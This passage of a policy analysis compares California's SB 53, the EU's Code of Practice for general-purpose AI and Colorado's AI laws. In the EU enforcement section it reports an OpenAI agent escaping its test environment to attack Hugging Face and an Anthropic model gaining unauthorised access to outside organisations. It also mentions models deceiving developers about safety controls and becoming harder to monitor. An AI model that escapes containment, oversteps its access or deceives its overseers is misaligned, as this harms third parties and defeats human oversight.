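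Disclosure also covers only what developers know and choose to reveal. Oil companies did not fully share their forecasts of climate change, and the group thinks independent assessment could have exposed the problem earlier. It wants outsiders to test AI models for the same reason. Many companies' terms of service forbid such testing, so researchers who find a flaw risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The report recommends protecting both these researchers and employees who report dangers.

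The report proposes requiring developers to report incidents after release and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggests starting with a short list of harms, because agencies in other fields have collected so many trivial reports that they missed the important ones. It also acknowledges that compulsory systems can miss a lot, as when doctors fail to report reactions to medicines.

The report's advice on thresholds mattered most in the later argument. Developers can estimate how much computing power they will use before training starts. Test results are a better guide to danger, but they aren't available until the model exists. According to the report, staff numbers and other general measures of company size are worse, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The group would use computing power, if at all, as an inexpensive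 first filter, and let officials replace the measure altogether when it stops working.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had a scaled-down bill, SB 53, before the legislature when the draft report appeared in March. In July he agreed to strengthen it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeatedly cited the final report as the reason. Developers would have to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous. They would also need an annual independent audit, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. To spare start-ups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue.

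By 11 September, Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's second analysis. He had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and taken away the attorney general's power to update the definitions. The Department of Technology would only advise the legislature on updates. The three business groups welcomed these amendments but still opposed the bill unless it changed further, while Anthropic supported it.

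In the table's last column, "veto" marks duties that Wiener did not carry over from SB 1047, "panel" marks changes that follow the report, and "bargaining" marks the amendments made from July to September 2025.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Bargaining, despite the panel's warning about company size |
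| Testing | Compulsory tests; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Large developers publish and follow their own plan for assessing risk; no ban on release | Veto; the panel favoured disclosure |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty | Veto; bargaining then removed a duty to disclose whether shutdown was possible |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue over harm or an imminent threat | No new liability for harm | Veto |
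| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Bargaining; the panel favoured outside assessment |
| Disclosure | Safety protocol, with secrets removed | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Panel; bargaining kept assessments of models in internal use confidential |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; most categories require actual harm | Panel for reports from the public and a narrow start; bargaining for the requirement of harm |
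| Whistleblowers | Employees of developers and their contractors | Developers' employees who work on safety risks | Panel for protection in general; bargaining removed contractors |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Veto for the percentages; bargaining for the low maximum |

For the model trained with $1 billion of computing, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The penalties cover different violations, since SB 1047's applied to harm and threats, while SB 53's applies to failures such as not publishing a report or not following the company's own framework. But even for a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

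### A cheaper rule or political cover

One reading is that the experts found a rule that kept most of the safety benefits at a much lower cost. The claim about cost is probably right, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes, so a rule can be useful even if it requires nothing new. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a report published under the law more weight than a voluntary one.

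It is much less clear that the law kept most of the safety. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon, and that its safeguards block most but not all requests for that help. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 allows the release if the developer's own framework does and the developer publishes a summary of its assessment. Bad publicity might stop the release, but the legal protection depends on how cautious the developer was when it wrote the framework. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

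The experts did not design this rule either. They described their approach as "trust but verify" and presented their principles as a package. SB 53 kept most of the disclosure but dropped the audits, the strongest means of verifying it, so the law requires less of developers than the experts recommended.

The timing counts against the other reading, that the panel gave politicians an excuse to drop the costly duties. The bill was already a reduced version of SB 1047 before the panel published anything. It became stricter in July, after the final report, and weaker again by September because of industry opposition. A panel meant to excuse a weak law would also probably not have reported growing evidence of danger, or called for independent assessment that the final law doesn't require.

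Both sides also quoted the panel's report against each other. The committee used it to justify audits, while the business groups used its warning about company size to argue that the $500 million threshold would miss dangerous models from small firms. That was also Newsom's first complaint about SB 1047. By that standard SB 53 is worse than SB 1047, because it has the same computing threshold and also exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

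The charge that the panel provided political cover is stronger when applied to how Newsom presented the result. The Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quoted him saying that the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and helping the industry thrive, and called the law responsive to the report. It did not mention that the audits had been dropped. The panel's three leaders were more careful, saying in the same announcement that the law "moves us towards" their principles. Of the four jobs of consultation, the panel was best at finding facts, and both sides accepted enough of its findings to quote them. The veto and the bargaining settled, for now, how much risk justifies stopping a release, which is partly a question of values.

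### The first year, and the laws of New York and Illinois

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, but the public has little official information on how well it works. Developers confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The first anonymised figures on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027, as is the Department of Technology's first advice on the law's definitions. The companies' frameworks and model reports are public, but they are weak evidence that the law has changed what companies do, because companies were already publishing such documents voluntarily.

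*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called one of the reporting duties a world first. The duty requires developers to tell the state if a model deceives them about its safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is the only kind of incident they must report even if nobody has been harmed.

The swarm of AI agents that alarmed Dario Amodei in 2026 did little damage, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless the agents had also deceived their developer about its controls. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours if a covered model had acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A government would want to hear about such an early warning, so requiring actual harm looks like a mistake, even if it was sensible to begin with a narrow definition.

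New York ended up close to California. The RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and required independent audits. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is shorter than California's.

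In July 2026, Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits start in 2028, two years before those California considered and dropped would have begun. The same few companies will be subject to both states' laws. If the Illinois auditors find that developers have been breaking the safety frameworks they published in California, that will be good evidence that disclosure alone was not enough. If several years of audits reveal nothing beyond the published reports, California's legislators will have a better case for having left audits out.

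## Joint drafting: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

California's experts gave their advice before the legislature wrote the law. In the EU, lawmakers first passed the AI Act, which sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission then invited those developers, universities, campaign groups and others to help work out what meeting the duties would involve. The result was a voluntary code of practice, the most ambitious attempt so far at co-regulation of AI.

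### Why the details went into a code

Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used to train it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm that comes from a model's most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But the Act doesn't specify which tests developers should run before a release, or how much they must find out about a dataset that somebody else collected.

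Lawmakers could have written these details into the Act, but they would have had to amend it whenever testing methods changed. Technical standards should eventually supply the details, and Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a way to make compliance easier until then. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its partner LobbyControl argue in their 2025 investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that technology companies lobbied successfully against binding duties. They say negotiators ended a 36-hour session in December 2023 by leaving important safeguards for copyright and fundamental rights to a voluntary code. Both explanations are plausible, because the same flexibility that makes a code easier to update than a law also makes it easier to weaken.

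Signing the code is voluntary, and companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way. Signing gives less protection than following an official technical standard would, because it creates no legal presumption that the company complies.

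Companies have some power over the code's contents because they can refuse to sign. Suppose a developer could prove its compliance independently for €10 million a year, and that following a basic version of the code would cost €7 million. If the drafters add outside safety evaluations costing €2 million, the developer will still sign. If they instead add checks on training data costing €4 million, it will refuse, unless it expects regulators to demand the same checks from companies that don't sign. The drafters can therefore ask for more when developers expect strict enforcement of the law. Developers were in a strong position in early 2025, because enforcement was more than a year away and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, was promising that the code would not create "any extra burden". One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code was "going to be a joke"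 if the large companies didn't sign.

### From the first call to the final text

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, invited interested people and organisations to join the drafting. It also ran an ordinary open call for comment, which drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

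Four groups shared the work. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. These experts wrote the text, so participants could comment and argue but did not vote on the wording.

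The Commission's participation figures vary. It reported nearly 1,000 people at the first meeting, about 1,000 stakeholders during the drafting and over 1,000 at the end. It has also given a figure of over 1,400, which is roughly the sum of the 1,000 participants and the 430 submissions to the open call. If the Commission added those numbers, it double-counted anyone who did both. Corporate Europe Observatory counts organisations instead, and reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400. Fewer people probably took an active part than the larger figures suggest, since the first draft drew 354 written submissions.

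The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Participants were supposed to have two weeks to comment in writing on each draft. If the AI Office kept to this for the first draft, the chairs had three weeks to read 354 submissions, about 17 a day, and rewrite the code. They accepted comments on the second draft over Christmas, until 15 January.

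The third draft was due in mid-February but appeared on 11 March, with comments open until 30 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those whose models might pose systemic risks. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the finished code, but the chairs delivered it on 10 July, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties took effect.

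The Code's delay did less damage than the missing standards for high-risk systems, which led the EU to postpone the duties on those systems. IAPP reported that technology businesses had pressed for a delay to the Act here too, but the Commission refused. It could refuse because companies, which had three weeks to decide whether to sign the Code, would not face fines for more than a year. Its enforcement powers over new models would not begin until August 2026, and it gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027.

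### Discrimination and copyright, draft by draft

The arguments over discrimination and copyright were among the fiercest, and the wording changed in ways that can be followed. The entries for the second and third drafts come from Corporate Europe Observatory:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must look for and reduce | Among "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Not one of the four named risks, but developers must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
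| Datasets collected by others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No such measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the model's terms |

Google and Microsoft both asked the EU's member states to make checks for discrimination optional. They used identical words for the request in their confidential papers, which suggests that the two rivals had coordinated. The third draft required developers to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members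 of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen about the change.

The companies had a legal argument, because the Act limits systemic risk to dangers that come specifically from a model's most advanced abilities, and a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. But the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have defended either version. This makes it hard to tell whether lobbying changed their minds or whether they read the law as the companies did.

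A stronger argument for the second draft is practical. Suppose 200 suppliers build CV-sorting software on one general-purpose model, and the model rates applicants with foreign names lower. The developer could find and correct the fault once for all of them. Otherwise each supplier would have to find it separately, and the EU has postponed the suppliers' duties to December 2027. Although a developer can't foresee every use of its model, hiring is a predictable one.

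The final code names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This list is close to what California calls catastrophic risk, and it leaves most ordinary harm to other parts of the Act. When enforcement began, however, the Commission still counted threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced developers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

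Companies fought even harder over copyright. Someone at a non-profit who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted outside evaluation of models, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft said that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof", because developers would have to show that they had respected copyright, rather than others having to show that they had not.

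That was a fair description of the proposal, and it was why the proposal appealed to authors. A novelist can't search a company's training data for her own books, whereas the developer can at least investigate where a dataset came from. Checking millions of texts would be expensive, though, and the records might be poor. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that companies had used authors' work without asking and that authors now had to prove it. The final code dropped the measure on datasets collected by others, so on this point the companies got more than the third draft had offered.

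However, not all the changes favoured the companies. The final code requires developers to put safeguards in place against infringing output, whereas the third draft required only reasonable efforts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which published its investigation before the final text appeared, claimed that large companies had weakened the code. That claim fits the changes on discrimination and datasets better than the change on infringing output.

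### Too much access or too little

The investigation's main criticism was that model developers had better access than other participants. The chairs held separate workshops for them in each round. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, which implies a little over 30 invitees. About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and plenary meetings. Participants in those meetings had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants told the investigators that they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

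The Commission describes the meetings differently, saying that participants could give spoken feedback and answer the chairs' questions through polls. It may have been that only those who applied in time could speak, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before anyone had seen the document to be discussed. The Commission had also promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but the investigators' sources said it had not done so.

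Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Industry critics put developers at about 4% of participants, although the code is meant only for them. That would be about 40 of the 1,000 participants, which is consistent with an invitation list of just over 30 companies. Those companies were about 8% of the approved organisations.

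Neither percentage is a good measure of influence, because the chairs did not decide by counting how many participants held each view. A developer with one seat in a plenary of 1,000 and four workshops with the chairs is better placed to influence them than a campaign group with only the seat. Staff numbers also matter, because everyone had the same deadline, but many campaign groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, while a large company could give each chapter to a different team.

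In the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission explained that it held the workshops because developers were the code's main addressees. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others. The Commission's explanation is a good reason for private workshops where the chairs needed facts that only developers have, because companies will say more about their tests without competitors' customers in the room. It is a poor reason for hearing developers privately on whether discrimination belongs on the list of risks, since running a model gives a company no special authority on that question. The chairs could have kept the technical sessions separate and debated the list with everyone present. Publishing the minutes, with trade secrets removed, would have helped in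 both cases.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. But civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders had walked out of the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though one of their representatives worried that staying would help officials "rubber stamp it".

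### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office also gave a support contract to two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and to CEPS, the think tank that had estimated the Act's costs. According to people who dealt with them, the three organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model developers. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

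In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected them. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman ruled on the complaint.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought the ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. CEPS had publicly disputed the €31 billion estimate, which supports his first point. Summarising the submissions is the most worrying part of the work, because chairs with three weeks to deal with 354 of them will depend on the summaries, and a summary can leave out an objection without anyone noticing. Publishing the submissions beside the summaries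 would let respondents check whether their objections were included.

The Ombudsman did look into a separate complaint about the content of the finished code. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the Act requires developers to keep information on the energy a model uses, including during its development, while the code seemed to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. The Ombudsman announced an inquiry early in 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*) and closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

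This exposes a weakness of joint drafting that has little to do with who attended the workshops. Voters could find out who in California's legislature had dropped the audits from SB 53, but nobody elected the 13 chairs who drafted the code. The Commission, which appointed them, says it can only accept or reject their text as a whole. It was never likely to reject the code over one clause after a year's work, with the duties about to apply. If the Commission is right about its powers, a clause that is mistaken or was written as a favour can survive even when the officials responsible for the law disagree with it. The Act still applies in full, so a court could decide that following the code is not enough, but a company that had relied on the code would then have good reason to feel misled.

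### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had some 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, so the clear leaders have all signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently, so they keep some influence over its interpretation.

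Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. In early 2025 it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU, and it argued that the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security because it considered the copyright rules excessive and other requirements harmful to innovation. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

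Meta's objection has some force in principle. If the chairs put a duty in the code that the Act does not contain, companies would face pressure to accept something lawmakers never passed. But signing was voluntary, and Meta declined. xAI's decision to accept the safety rules despite disliking the copyright rules is more informative. It suggests that xAI expected to avoid few of the safety chapter's requirements by staying out, which may mean that the chapter was well judged or that it was undemanding.

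The refusals did not make the code ineffective, because companies that don't sign must still meet the same duties in another way. If the code had been a purely voluntary promise, the EU would have had no leverage over Meta once it refused to sign. How much leverage the EU has depends on whether the AI Office demands as much of companies outside the code as of those that signed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

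According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, 3% is $300 million, while the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

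The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said that not every developer had received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

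More than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered earlier informal questions, received questions about copyright. So the companies' success in softening the code's copyright chapter did not free them from their duties under the Act, and it left them with less guidance on how to meet those duties.

The code's rules on outside evaluators are still being developed. Under the final text, independent evaluators must test the most advanced models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception would be easy to claim if developers could decide who counts as qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office consulted experts from 19 organisations on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' skills and their financial and managerial independence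 from developers, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns about some of the criteria. The consultation was especially useful because it put a narrow question to people who knew the subject, and they received a written reply to the points they raised. However, the evaluators have an interest in the result, since a low score could lose them work.

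Accidents during the developers' own testing posed a harder challenge. The attack on Hugging Face came from an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment, and in the same summer an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still being tested.

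Both companies had signed the code, so a signature does not guarantee that a model will stay in its test environment. Two incidents are too few to show whether the code made such escapes less likely. The legal dispute matters more for co-regulation. The Commission had described the code as a guide to compliance over a model's whole life cycle, which includes testing before release. If the lawyers are right, the code's commitments about that stage go further than the law does. The AI Office could then publicly press a signatory to keep those commitments but might not be able to fine it. A code cannot extend the law, so lawmakers would have to amend the Act to close the gap.

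By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the speed and staffing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

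The same issue of the newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, including Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers joined them. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawal of models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A developer can report that its evaluations found no serious danger, or that it used less computing power than it did, and the AI Office needs its own specialists and equipment to check such claims.

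## Negotiation among affected groups: Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI law was the first in the country to regulate AI broadly in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The governor asked for changes as he signed it, and companies and campaigners bargained for two years over what duties the law should impose, whereas in the EU they argued about how to carry out duties that lawmakers had already fixed. The Colorado law never took effect, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower one.

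### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 dealt with ordinary harm from AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone's job, loan, home, schooling, insurance, health care or legal affairs. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and "deployers", the businesses that use the systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2024) noted that the law applied whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

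Under this law, an employer using CV-sorting software would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact and review it every year. It would have had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data, and offer rejected applicants an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible. If the employer discovered discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The developer would have had to supply the documents needed for the assessment. The law presumed that a business that did all this had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

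The impact assessment was the most important protection because an employer can compare thousands of results, while a rejected applicant sees only one. But employers whose software was fair would also have had to pay for assessments.

### A signature with reservations

The sponsors introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it 28 days later. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce it, later complained about this speed, saying in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) that the bill would have benefited from a fuller process of reflection and feedback. Opponents included business groups and the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, whose representative testified against the bill at a House hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

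Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May and urged industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024)). He worried about its effect on the technology industry and would have preferred a single federal approach (The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). A week later, business groups thanked the sponsors for some improvements but told Polis that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)).

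In a June open letter, Polis, Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law and affirmed that discrimination is illegal and wrong (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). So before any negotiation began, businesses knew that the governor, the law's only enforcer and its main sponsor all expected it to change.

### The task force and its four categories

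The legislature had already set up a forum for the negotiation by turning a task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Four of its 26 members were legislators, including Rodriguez, the chair. The others came from companies, business associations, consumer and civil rights groups, unions, universities and state government. None were chosen by lot, unlike the participants in a citizens' poll on the same law.

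The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. In October it heard from ten companies and business groups and three public-interest speakers. In December, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) presented the requests of three business associations. The associations wanted narrower definitions, a chance to correct violations before any penalty, and an end to compulsory self-reporting. They also wanted to replace the right to appeal with an opportunity to report concerns to the attorney general.

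Businesses called the appeals process "untenable" (Sealover, *Business leaders plead for changes in state's new AI law*). If 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 might appeal. But a report to the attorney general would not help an applicant whom the software rejected because of a mistake in her employment record. Some groups told the task force that the law did too little. Public-interest groups responded to concerns about trade secrets by saying that the disclosures were meant to reveal discrimination, not to help competitors (Byte Back, *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing*).

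The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, sorted the disputes by how close the parties were to agreement:

| State of the dispute | Example from the report |
|---|---|
| Apparent agreement | None named; the report mentions only "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes" |
| Agreement likely with more time | Which decisions count as consequential |
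| Agreement depends on other parts of the law | When companies must give the attorney general information |
| Firm disagreement | Whether developers and deployers should have a duty of care at all |

Bargaining lets groups trade one clause for another, which they can't do by voting on each clause separately. In the example in the third row, consumer groups might accept less reporting to the attorney general if people affected by a decision got a better explanation of it. Neither side has to change its values, as long as each gives up something it cares about less than what it gets.

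The disputes in the last row included most of what would determine the law's reach and cost. The parties also disagreed firmly about the meaning of "substantial factor", the right to appeal, trade secrets, the chance to correct violations, the partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, and the attorney general's power to make rules. The task force made no recommendation on any of these. Its report was still useful because legislators could see where further talks might help and where they would probably have to choose.

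### From February 2026 to June, and then to January

Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular 2025 session, despite Weiser's support for revising it. Polis called a special session that August, where legislators considered several competing bills. Complete Colorado (2025), an outlet owned by a free-market think tank, reported that more than one had cleared committee. TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law* (2025) asked legislators to postpone the law and make "targeted improvements". Legislators postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and deferred the improvements.

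Polis then set up a working group, which delivered a new framework in March 2026. A month later, nobody had introduced a bill based on it, and the session was due to end in mid-May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the eventual law to the group's report, though it describes the group as a bipartisan legislative committee.

On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law. The company argued, among other things, that the rules on discrimination would violate developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to make their models express views the state preferred. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case. This was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

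Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. In their joint motion, he promised not to write rules until the legislative session ended and not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the rules were finished (quoted in StateScoop, *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit*, 2026). On 27 April, the judge barred penalties against companies for any violation occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

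Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told StateScoop that AI was already causing "real and documented harms" in decisions about people's lives. He said many parties had been working to improve the law, but it was "well past time" for its protections to take effect.

### What the legislature did in 2026

The sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, four days after the judge's order. The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). The 2024 act had passed by 23 to 11 and 41 to 22. Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May and called it "a model for the rest of the country" (The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026)).

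The duties in the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) cover decisions made from 1 January 2027. The 14 May effective date on the legislature's page applies only to a few provisions, such as the power to make rules. So as of early December 2026, no employer or lender has had to comply with either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge might delay the start again.

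| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty; existing discrimination law applies, and developers and deployers share liability according to fault |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required, but companies must keep records for three years |
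| Developer's documents for deployers | Required | Required, with notice of important updates |
| Notice to the person affected | Required | A prominent public notice is enough before the decision; after an adverse one, an explanation within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
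| Chance to correct a violation | None guaranteed | 60 days, until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties if they have fewer than 50 employees | No exemption by size |

The new law also exempts much of health care and insurance, where other rules apply. It no longer covers decisions about legal services.

Polis and the sponsors presented the result as good for both sides. Rodriguez and his co-sponsor stressed transparency and rules that businesses could reasonably follow, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A consumer group could reply that the new rights mainly help people find mistakes in their own cases. A rejected applicant will learn that software ranked her and can correct a wrong date on her record, but she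 will not learn whether it ranks women lower on average. Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to check for that. Employers still have some reason to check, because applicants who suspect discrimination can sue under existing law.

### What bargaining settled and what it left open

The opportunity to correct violations looks like an ordinary compromise. Businesses got the 60 days they wanted, but not for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. The right to human review is also a compromise. Businesses had wanted to replace it with reports to the attorney general, so keeping it was a gain for consumer groups, but the qualifier "commercially reasonable" gives employers a way to refuse costly reviews. The rules on information resemble the trade that the task force had described. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general, and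 people who receive an adverse decision get an explanation.

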